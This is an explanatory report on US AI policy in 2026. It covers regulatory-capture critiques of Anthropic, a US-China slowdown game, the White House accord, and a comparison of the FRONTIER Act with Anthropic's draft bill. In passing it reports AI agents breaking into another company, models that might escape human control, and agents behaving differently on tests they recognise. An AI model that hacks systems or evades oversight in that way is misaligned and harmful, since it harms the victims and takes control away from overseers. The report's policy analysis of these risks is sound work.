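Nearly all of these powers also depend on someone choosing to use them, which is the weakness in Trump's idea of a clever president as the only guardrail. The president would have to learn of the danger in time, believe it, and find a law that fits. A president who has told the public that AI takeover is a hoax may be slow to believe the danger is real. The arrangement also would not last, since Trump's term ends in January 2029. A standing rule, such as the compulsory testing that Amodei proposed in June, would apply whoever was president.

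### What the government had stopped Anthropic from doing

Trump did not say which bad things his administration had prevented. ABC News points to the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a security risk and to a temporary ban on an advanced model (the June export restriction).

That restriction gives his claim some support. For 18 days it kept Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from customers, some of whom might have used them for hacking, and "potentially bad" is a fair description of that risk. But the risk came from other people's use of the models, and officials did not accuse Anthropic of planning an attack.

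The Pentagon dispute supports him much less, because the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing to allow certain military uses of Claude. Neither episode shows that the government had stopped Anthropic from building a model that could escape human control.

### Xi's announcement and Google's Finnish data centers

Trump did not say where or when Xi had announced a hands-off policy, as Stan noted, and without a date or a text his claim has no support. The two governments were probably in contact, since Xi was due to visit the United States later that month, but if Trump was repeating something from a private conversation, it was not an announcement.

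It is also a poor description of Chinese policy. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public many kinds of generative AI, including chatbots that could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, it has also required labels on AI-generated content. Trump could reply, with a better argument than the one he made, that these rules mostly serve censorship and information control and do not limit how capable a model may become. The United States did lead China, as he boasted, but by a matter of months on most comparisons of models, so "by a lot" overstated it.

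Trump's claim about Google is better supported, because the company had said the week before that it would invest €13 billion in Finland. That investment was for four data center sites, however, rather than the single "massive Plant" Trump described. He cited no statement from Google to support his claim that American permits had driven it there. He wrote that he was "not happy about this" and wanted the company to "change their thinking".

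Google opened a data center in 2011 in a former paper mill at Hamina, on Finland's south coast, where it uses cold seawater for cooling. In 2024 it announced another €1 billion for the site. Finland has a cool climate and gets most of its electricity from nuclear, wind and water power, which suits Google because it has promised to cut its emissions. A data center there is also closer to Google's European customers than one in Ohio, so it can serve them faster.

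Permits may still have been one consideration. Local opposition in the United States was strong and had caused some projects to fail. But Google was building on a much larger scale at home. In November 2025 it had announced $40 billion of investment in Texas alone by 2027, about two and a half times what it planned for Finland.

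## Mid-September: the case against the calls, and the replies

Other critics shared Trump's doubts about the executives who wanted to slow AI, and argued the case better than he did. Some suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect their profits. Others thought that the companies could slow down without any rules, that slowing down would let China take the lead, or that Amodei had exaggerated the danger.

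### Regulation that suits the regulated

When Trump asked who had ever seen an industry's leaders call for regulation that could ruin them, he seems to have meant that the executives were being foolish. A more cynical answer is that they do not expect the rules to ruin them. Vice President JD Vance accepted that AI carries risks but suspected a "Trojan horse", presumably a business advantage hidden inside a safety proposal. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly his "AI czar", had been making this charge for almost a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Fortune (2025).

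Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households a dollar a year and brings five companies $20 million each. The companies will pay lobbyists to get the rule, but no household will spend a day fighting over a dollar, so the rule can pass without anyone being corrupt or insincere. Stigler wrote that industries can get subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors from the state this way.

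Trump's question has several answers in history, and the airlines are especially relevant because Amodei wants to regulate AI roughly as the government regulates aircraft. In the 1920s the American aviation industry pressed for federal safety rules because crashes were frightening away customers. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, officials began licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft. Flying became safer, and the companies gained passengers. In 1938 the airlines won a very different law, which let federal officials decide who could fly which routes and at what price. Those officials admitted no new major airline over the next 40 years. Fares within California, which they did not control, were roughly half those of comparable flights between states. The established airlines gained at their passengers' expense until Congress dismantled the system in 1978.

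Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Its smaller rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Their criticism had some merit, because limits on advertising make it hard to take customers from the leading brand. But health groups also wanted the law, and it probably benefited smokers' children as well as Philip Morris.

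DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. In 1986 it supported international limits on them. It feared that the United States would otherwise restrict American producers alone, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, and the ozone layer is now recovering. But CFCs were only a small part of DuPont's business, while Anthropic sells little besides AI.

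Industries have therefore asked for regulation many times, though not for regulation they expected to ruin them. Amodei does not expect ruin either. He wrote in his September essay that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a good reply to Trump, but it is also what Stigler would have expected the head of a leading company to write.

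The effect on competitors would depend on their size. Small startups would see little effect, because Amodei's June proposal covered only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. His co-founder Jack Clark had argued in 2025 that simple rules with such thresholds could benefit "the entire ecosystem", as The Decoder reported. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the June proposal also tied penalties to a company's global revenue, so the largest companies would face the heaviest penalties.

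Companies just behind the leaders have more reason to worry. Testing a frontier model and hosting evaluators costs a smaller company a larger share of its sales. Limiting the speed of progress would also tend to keep the current leaders ahead, much as advertising limits did for Marlboro. Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. It had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Slower progress would let every leading company earn money from each model for longer before a better one replaced it. This is why antitrust law normally stops competitors from holding back products together.

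Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could lose the most. A company cannot recall such a model or monitor its use, so it could not comply with a rule that required either. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about the risks of powerful open models, and that companies selling closed models stood to benefit from the scrutiny. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported a similar point from a critic in Beijing, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

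The evaluators could also come under the industry's influence. Karpf asks who would pay them, and how much, when Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth of that would soon apply to work for Anthropic, while evaluators paid the same would depend on the industry's money. He compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned large fees from Enron and failed to stop its fraud. METR refuses payment, which helps with part of the problem but cannot stop its staff from leaving for better pay. The government could collect a fee from every frontier company and pay evaluators itself, as it already does with some bank supervisors.

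Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but notes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman, whom Karpf trusts less, had said he would put off selling OpenAI's shares. The investor Reid Hoffman had defended Anthropic in 2025 as "one of the good guys", but his firm owned part of it. Arguments about character settle little here, because an honest person can easily come to favor rules that suit his company.

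The details of a law would be better evidence. A law that sets standards any competent newcomer can meet would resemble the aviation rules of 1926, while one that lets existing companies or friendly officials decide who may compete would resemble those of 1938. Anthropic could also show good faith by supporting provisions that burden it more than its rivals, such as a longer wait for whichever company is ahead. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. A company that wanted oversight and no advantage should also welcome such enforcement.

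Amodei's plan as it stood in September would probably favor the largest companies over those just behind them. That is a reason to write the rules carefully and not let the companies draft them alone. But any serious limit on frontier models will affect competition between the few companies that make them, so this effect is a weak argument for having no rules.

### Slowing down without waiting for rules

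Sacks also told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without first demanding rules. This was a fair challenge, because nobody was forcing them to train their next models. They also made the strongest models on the market, so progress at the frontier would slow if both held back.

He had been consistent about this. When the administration itself restricted access to advanced models in June, he warned that the country would deviate from Trump's "pro-innovation" strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In August he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments that many Americans associate with long queues. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true but does not answer Sacks's challenge, because a company that believes its next model is dangerous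 should not need a regulator to tell it to wait.

The companies blame competition, as their employees had in July. If one of them delays a model by three months, it has to sell its old model against newer ones, and business customers can often switch easily. It then has less money for the computing power its next model needs, and may lose researchers who want to work on the strongest systems. Its rivals keep building, so the delay does little to make the public safer.

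Altman accepted much of Sacks's argument. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote in a post quoted by ABC News, adding that OpenAI would need the government's help "for international coordination". By that standard, OpenAI could have slowed down at once, but about two weeks earlier, on 28 August, it had started training its most powerful model yet.

Amodei's account of Anthropic's history also supports Sacks's argument. In November Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, Anthropic still remained at or near the front, so restraint cannot be as ruinous as the companies sometimes imply. He also argued that a leading company has more influence on how others behave, but admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

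Sacks is right about modest measures, since a company can let in evaluators, report its accidents and wait a few weeks before using a new model without anyone's permission. He is much less convincing about the extra year or two that Amodei wants, because a company that stopped for that long would probably lose its place at the frontier to others. The companies could agree to a long delay together, but that would raise antitrust problems, and Sacks's advice covers only what each company does alone.

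A real delay would be the best test. If a company held back a model for three months and kept most of its customers and staff, its executives would struggle to explain why they could not do so again. If rivals overtook it in that time, the case for a common rule would be much stronger.

### The lead over China

The objection Trump cared about most was that a slower America would lose to China. Leavy (2026) makes this case more fully in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy argues that a country can win by making the open model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of doing either. China already leads in open models. People downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months, and developing countries are coming to depend on Chinese AI. Downloads measure popularity more than ability,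 but a government can gain considerable influence from popular software.

Sacks drew a similar lesson in July from Kimi K3, a strong open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. He argued that America had won the internet through "permissionless innovation" and should win AI the same way, with targeted measures against particular risks. Axios interpreted this as a warning about approval requirements that Beijing would not copy. Kimi K3 shows that the American lead was small even without such requirements. But because the United States had none while Moonshot was building the model, it is not evidence that they help China catch up.

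In a simple game that illustrates the problem, the United States and China each choose to slow down or race. A country that slows down loses 1 point in delayed benefits. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gains 4 points from its lead and the other loses 4. If either races, both also lose points for the danger of a disaster, which would cross borders. A country that thinks the danger is moderate puts this loss at 3 points, and one that thinks it is severe puts it at 8. The numbers are invented, but they are enough to show how the choice changes.

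| What happens | Score for a country that sees moderate danger | Score for a country that sees severe danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | −1 | −1 |
| It races and the other slows | +1 | −4 |
| It slows and the other races | −8 | −13 |
| Both race | −3 | −8 |

A country that sees moderate danger should race whatever the other does. If the other slows down, racing gives it +1 instead of −1, and if the other races, racing gives it −3 instead of −8. If both countries reason this way, both race and each ends up with −3, although each could have had −1 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In this version of the game, Sacks and Leavy are right that the United States should not slow down by itself.

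Severe danger changes only half of that reasoning. If the other country slows, it is now better to slow too, since −1 is better than −4. If the other country races, it is still better to race, because the danger will be there anyway and only who leads is undecided. The decision therefore depends on trust, and with these scores a country should slow only if it thinks the other is more than 62.5 percent likely to do the same.

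Verification helps in both cases. If each country could quickly detect the other breaking an agreement and would then start racing again, neither could race alone for long. They would be left with both slowing, at −1, or both racing, at −3 or −8, and slowing is better in either case. This would not work if detection were slow, because a country that cheated unnoticed for a year might build up a lead.

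The United States and China may also disagree about the danger. If Americans see a severe risk and the Chinese see a moderate one, without verification China will race even if the United States slows. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) therefore wants to make China and American skeptics "properly scared". With good verification, China would not need to be as frightened as Amodei, but it would still have to think that racing was worse than a short delay.

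The table leaves out the United States' existing lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Suppose staying behind costs China another 3 points whenever both countries slow. Its score for a deal falls to −4, which is worse than the −3 it gets from a race under moderate danger, so it refuses. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress. If that threat lowered China's score for racing to −5, the deal would become the better choice. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), Hal Brands also wants China to show restraint in return but, as the title implies, he thinks the United States can slow down without losing.

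The same game describes two AI companies. The large difference is that a government can force both companies to keep a bargain, but no government has that power over the United States and China.

Amodei called the question of China the toughest dilemma. He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He thought a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger", because Chinese projects would take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid and, if nothing went wrong, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wanted the United States to extend its lead by refusing to sell China advanced chips and chip-making equipment, stopping smuggling, and preventing Chinese companies from renting the same computing power in data centers abroad. He believed these measures could widen America's lead "significantly over the next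 3-5 years", as quoted in the Chinese state media article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026). A slowdown by both countries would come later and need China's cooperation.

This answer is coherent, but the lead seems too short for it. Two estimates compare open models, where China leads, with the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, put the overall gap at about three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

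If both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, a three-month lead would let American companies work at three-quarters speed for a year before China caught up, and a six-month lead would let them work at half speed for a year. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, and Lifland's group thinks even that would be far too little.

These estimates may be too low. They compare models that companies have released, and American companies keep stronger ones to themselves. A model can also match another on public tests and still be less useful in practice. Computing power matters too, because even a country with an equally clever model needs a great deal of it to run millions of AI agents. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what it means to lead in AI, since one country could have better models while the other has more robots and factories. That is a good question for anyone who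 thinks a lead of a few months would decide between freedom and conquest. Bauschard also warns that China might attack Taiwan or American interests if it thought an overwhelming American lead was about to become permanent.

The gap might close more slowly than the simple arithmetic implies, because China's progress depends partly on America's. In July Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were catching up rapidly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If American companies released better models less often, those rivals would have less to copy. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much distillation matters, and Anthropic had an interest in stressing it because it was asking for tighter export controls at the time.

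Beijing's first response was hostile. The Foreign Ministry called Amodei's warning "fearmongering", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the essay was further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reported. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Governments have often done both, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed arms treaties while competing fiercely. But if Washington keeps its chip controls whatever China does, as Amodei wants, it cannot offer to relax them in return for a slowdown.

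According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), Amodei said in early December that he would support a pause if other countries could verify it and China took part. This is close to the agreement that works in the game. A serious test of the China objection would be to offer Beijing such a deal with inspections and see whether it refused. Meanwhile, engineers could find out how well one country can detect large training runs in another. Until someone has tried both, the objection is strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone, fairly weak against a slowdown of a few weeks, and not an argument against better monitoring of models that American companies already have.

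### Doubts about the alarm

Some history supports Huang and others who find the alarm excessive. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then led research, held back the full version of its GPT-2 model because people might misuse it. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 now looks harmless. In 2023 thousands of people signed a letter asking for a pause, which Amodei himself still thinks would have made little sense. A skeptic could reasonably expect the warnings of 2026 to look just as premature in a few years.

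Sacks had said in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). His main point was that no single model was about to pull far ahead, because five large American companies were competing closely, though he added that this could change. So far he has been right about the competition, and the small gap with China also supports his point. But companies can be closely matched and still all have trouble controlling their models. The companies also say that the competition that reassured Sacks prevents them from slowing down.

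Doubts about timing and doubts about the danger itself lead to different policies. Legg thought claims of AGI were premature, yet he signed the July statement calling for the means to slow down. Someone who expects dangerous AI in ten years should still want companies to start developing evaluations and inspection methods now, because these take time to develop, but has much less reason to accept slower progress in the meantime. People who think AI will never escape human control have little reason to support either, except as a defense against hackers and other criminals.

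Trump denied that the danger exists. Huang thinks a company should pause if it feels out of control, so he evidently accepts that this can happen. His disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how likely a loss of control is, how soon it might come and who should decide. Someone can also think disaster is unlikely, as Shah of Google DeepMind does, and still want to be able to see it coming.

The failed warnings are a better reason to doubt predictions about timing than to doubt the danger. GPT-2 could not act on its own, while OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026. That attack makes it hard to argue that AI agents will do only what their developers want. It does not show whether a far more harmful attack is one year away or ten, and Amodei's forecast of 6–12 months deserves considerable doubt.

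Embedded evaluators could help settle the argument about timing by measuring how fast models are improving inside the companies and how much of that improvement comes from AI doing the research. To judge the danger itself, researchers need to know whether agents misbehave less as they become more capable and as companies fix the causes of earlier incidents. Huang would have a much better case if serious misbehavior became steadily rarer on tests the models could not recognize as tests. If such misbehavior continued in stronger models after the companies had tried hard to remove it, waiting for more proof would become very difficult to defend.

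## September to November: Congress, voters and markets

House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted that AI needed guardrails but wanted the companies to create them. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, he called for "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", ABC News reported. He wanted industry leaders to settle the matter in "one big meeting". But he told CNN that he opposed a moratorium, and that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to MPR News.

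Johnson and Vance backed Trump after his posts of 14 September, while Democrats called on Congress to act, Stan reported. Vance did accept, though, that AI carried risks. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, was among those who condemned the posts. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had already criticized Republicans for letting members go home for the last part of September, which left little time to pass anything before the November election.

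### The White House lunch

It is unclear whether the officials met that week, as Kevin Hassett had expected. The big meeting Johnson wanted took place at the White House on Tuesday, 29 September. Trump had dined privately with Amodei two nights before. *White House to convene Trump, Johnson and AI leaders Tuesday on safety* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) calls the dinner Trump's first one-on-one meeting with the head of a leading AI company. But an anonymous source told the Associated Press that Trump had also met Altman privately in Dallas earlier in the month, which would make that claim wrong.

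On the morning of the lunch, Johnson said of the guardrails, "I hope it's voluntary", and added that the companies could "see the handwriting on the wall" (Political Wire, *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are 'Voluntary'*, 2026). At the lunch, Trump sat between Jensen Huang and Elon Musk. Kinnard's *'We can't stifle it'* (2026) reports that Amodei, Jeff Bezos and the heads of Google, Meta and Microsoft also attended, and that Greg Brockman represented OpenAI.

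Trump and the executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration has called artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, since September, though most people in the field reserve the term for AI far beyond human ability. Johnson summed up the accord as "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review", in remarks his office released as *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026). External review is close to what Amodei had asked for in his first step. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would mainly risk embarrassment. The signatories acknowledged that turning its steps into law "over time" might make sense, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

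When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." He also said that the Justice Department and the FBI provided regulation "automatically". This repeats his September claim about existing law and has the same gaps. The executives agreed to win over communities near data centers by giving more money to local schools or helping to lower energy costs. That might reduce much of the public opposition without making any model safer.

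Johnson did not promise a law. He recalled that a Senate group had published 31 pages of principles in May 2024 and a House task force had published its own that December, and said that much of this work was already obsolete. A law naming particular tests for particular models would age badly, but Congress usually deals with this by letting an agency update the rules, and the main AI bill in the House would do the same.

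### Republicans who wanted more

While the executives were in town, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board at least 45 days with a new frontier model before release, while Trump's voluntary framework allows the government up to 30. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

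Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected, and the bill failed without a vote. It is therefore unknown how many Republicans would have supported it.

Cruz's reasons differed from Trump's. He said he shared the concerns about AI safety, and he was already working on a bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. He thought Warner's board would have too much power, preferred a role for "independent judges", and wanted any federal standard to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws.

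Josh Hawley of Missouri broke with Trump most clearly. On the day of the lunch, he argued in the Washington Post for mandatory testing of frontier models before deployment, on national security grounds. He also planned a separate bill on AI companies' liability. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, doubted that one meeting could solve the problem. He was interested in some form of certification but would start from rules that the companies thought they could accept, a position close to Johnson's.

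Three House Republicans had backed compulsory oversight and rejected a purely voluntary approach in July, well before Trump's posts, so they were not responding to him. On this evidence, few Republicans openly defied the president, though several clearly took the risk more seriously than he did.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Those three Republicans sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

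Meanwhile, Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and people who had expected Anthropic to ask for the strictest rules in Washington were dismayed. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
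| Independent evaluators | Need a license, which the Commerce Department can revoke | Register with the department and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal court, if the department persuades it |
| What a block can cover | Development, deployment or internal use | Release or use |
| State laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Federal law overrides them | Federal law overrides them |
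| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | No specific ban | Banned |

Both bills define a catastrophe in nearly the same way, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic's draft also requires the risk to be foreseeable and imminent. The July attack on Hugging Face fell far below these thresholds, but officials could still act under either bill if they thought a similar swarm was about to do much more harm.

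**Licensing.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed evaluator. To get a license under the bill, an evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. The department would revoke the license if those methods became obsolete, or if the evaluator failed to warn that models it had verified were not safe enough.

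Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI thinks that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator known for failing models could still lose future customers. Companies would also hire their own evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, but that act could put a lax evaluator out of business.

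The FRONTIER Act also has a weakness, because it counts a model as safe enough if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within ten years, and anyone who expects benefits that large can justify a great deal of risk. Much would depend on how strictly the department wrote the detailed rules.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator who warned that a model inside a company was about to escape would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model immediately with a provisional order, without advance notice if there was no time for it. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the company could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the decision. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep.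 Lori Trahan's office puts the penalty for disobeying an order at up to $10 million per violation per day. The power would extend to models in internal use, including the kind that did most of the damage in July, which Trump's framework for early access would not cover.

Anthropic would make the department go to court first. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. It is hard to see the reason for this omission. Calvin said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

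Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. In June the Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models offline with a letter, and in August Judge Lin had found that the administration had punished the company for its speech. A hostile secretary could use a 45-day order in the same way. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, compared the court's role to the one it plays in urgent workplace safety cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that even in those cases the government can get a court order without first notifying the employer. He thought officials should take a frontier model down first and argue later, because some mistakes can't be undone.

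The FRONTIER Act strikes the better balance because it lets the government act within hours and still gives the company a hearing and a route to the courts. A temporary loss of revenue is also easier to fix than a model's escape. A few changes could bring Anthropic's version closer, such as letting a judge grant a short emergency block before hearing from the company.

Both bills would override parts of state frontier AI laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but leave child-protection laws alone. Anthropic's draft goes further and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It also doesn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so with state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim found this indefensible because Anthropic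 co-founder Jack Clark thought full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials update most of its requirements, but they could raise and not lower the threshold of computing power above which a model counts as frontier (10^26 operations). As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so some dangerous future models might fall below the threshold.

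The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that critics objected to a similar provision in Anthropic's draft that bars other agencies from suspending a model. Cimino said that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the draft would still have allowed the Commerce Department's action in June.

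After the leak, Cimino admitted that the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company is able to shut down its own model. He was less definite about the other complaints. He said it was time to re-evaluate the threshold for a catastrophe. He offered only more discussion about the power to block models, though he agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

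Hashim credits the draft with good rules on company security and with provisions on failed containment and automated AI research that improve on the FRONTIER Act. It might also have been easier to pass, since Cruz had said he wanted judges involved, and Cimino said some members had deep reservations about any bill that did not constrain state or federal regulation. But the draft included none of the pacing Amodei had called for in September. Cimino said those ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law.

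### What the polls measured

Public opinion gave members of Congress little reason to return quickly to Trump's position. In an NBC News poll, 70 percent of respondents were more worried than excited about AI, and 69 percent opposed having a data center in their area, as did 57 percent of Republicans. Gallup's results on data centers earlier in the year were close to these. The differences may well be sampling error, since a typical national poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points, and a larger one for the members of one party.

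NBC's question about data centers, like Gallup's, is weak evidence of what people think about AI itself. NBC's question about worry is broader, but it does not separate fear of losing a job from fear of losing control of AI. Someone who is worried about AI may still distrust the government to regulate it.

AP-NORC's October survey, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), addressed the dispute more directly. Most adults share Amodei's complaint about speed, but they may not share his remedy. People who think AI is developing "too fast" could support a law, a voluntary slowdown or simply more time for schools and workers to adjust. Concern also does not keep people from using the technology. In the same survey, 21 percent of adults said that they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue.

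None of these figures measures how many people believed Trump when he called the danger a hoax. To find out, a pollster could ask people whether they think the warnings are sincere, and mention Trump to only half of them. Hearing his name would make many Republicans more likely to agree with him and many Democrats less likely, so comparing the two halves would show how much of the response was about AI. A useful question about slowing AI down would also have to mention the drawbacks, such as later medical advances or a smaller lead over China.

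### The market on 14 September

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so investors in New York could not trade on it until Monday, 14 September. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 percent that day. A slowdown could hurt Nvidia, because companies that train fewer or smaller models need fewer of its chips.

But Trump promised that same Monday to protect AI from its critics, which should have helped the shares, and Huang was playing down the danger in public. The closing price reflects all of this and whatever else investors learned that day. Trump's first post came 28 minutes after the market opened and his last three came after it closed, so minute-by-minute prices would better show which news mattered. An analyst would also subtract the movement of the whole market and of other chipmakers. Nvidia's stock is volatile and has fallen by 3 percent or more on many days without any proposal to slow AI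 down.

Even if Amodei's essay caused the whole fall, that would only mean that investors expected Nvidia to earn less. A chipmaker's share price reflects very little of the harm that a dangerous model might do to everyone else, so it is a poor measure of whether a slowdown was wise.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and will take control in January 2027. AI was a newly prominent issue in the campaign, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills, which they blamed on data centers. Barack Obama had urged Democrats in September to campaign on a plan for AI safety, but most of the issues WilmerHale lists are closer to voters' everyday lives than the loss of control that worried Amodei.

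*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in Transformer, which also published Hashim's criticism of Anthropic, gives AI a smaller role in the result, finding that the issue did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The two accounts are compatible, because candidates can talk about a subject constantly without changing many votes. A party that wins nearly everywhere has also probably benefited from something larger than AI, and only a survey asking voters for their reasons could show how much AI contributed.

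Transformer also reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring AI safety did well. These results may affect the next Congress more than the issue's effect on votes, since members who see industry money fail have less reason to fear it. The results are weaker evidence of what voters wanted, because if the industry's groups backed more Republicans, they would have done poorly in a Democratic landslide regardless of voters' views on AI.

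WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas could matter quickly, because a committee can demand a company's internal safety records without passing a law or asking the president. Legislation will be slower. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Johnson will lose control of the House floor and Cruz will lose control of his committee, but Senate Republicans can still filibuster a bill if the Democrats have fewer than 60 votes.

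According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses, so a bill that Trump opposed would need many Republican votes. Democrats could try to win those votes by agreeing to override some state laws, as Cruz wants, but the more they conceded, the stronger the federal rules would have to be to make the deal worthwhile.

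## Late September to December: Trump's talks with Xi about AI

While Trump was calling the fear of AI a hoax, his officials were preparing to discuss AI with China. He and Xi had agreed at their May meeting in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), a report for the state-run China Daily. By July, officials expected Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the American side in a first round in September, before Xi came to Washington (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Trump had agreed to the talks four months before his posts of 14 September and let them go ahead, so talking to Xi after the posts was not a change of course.

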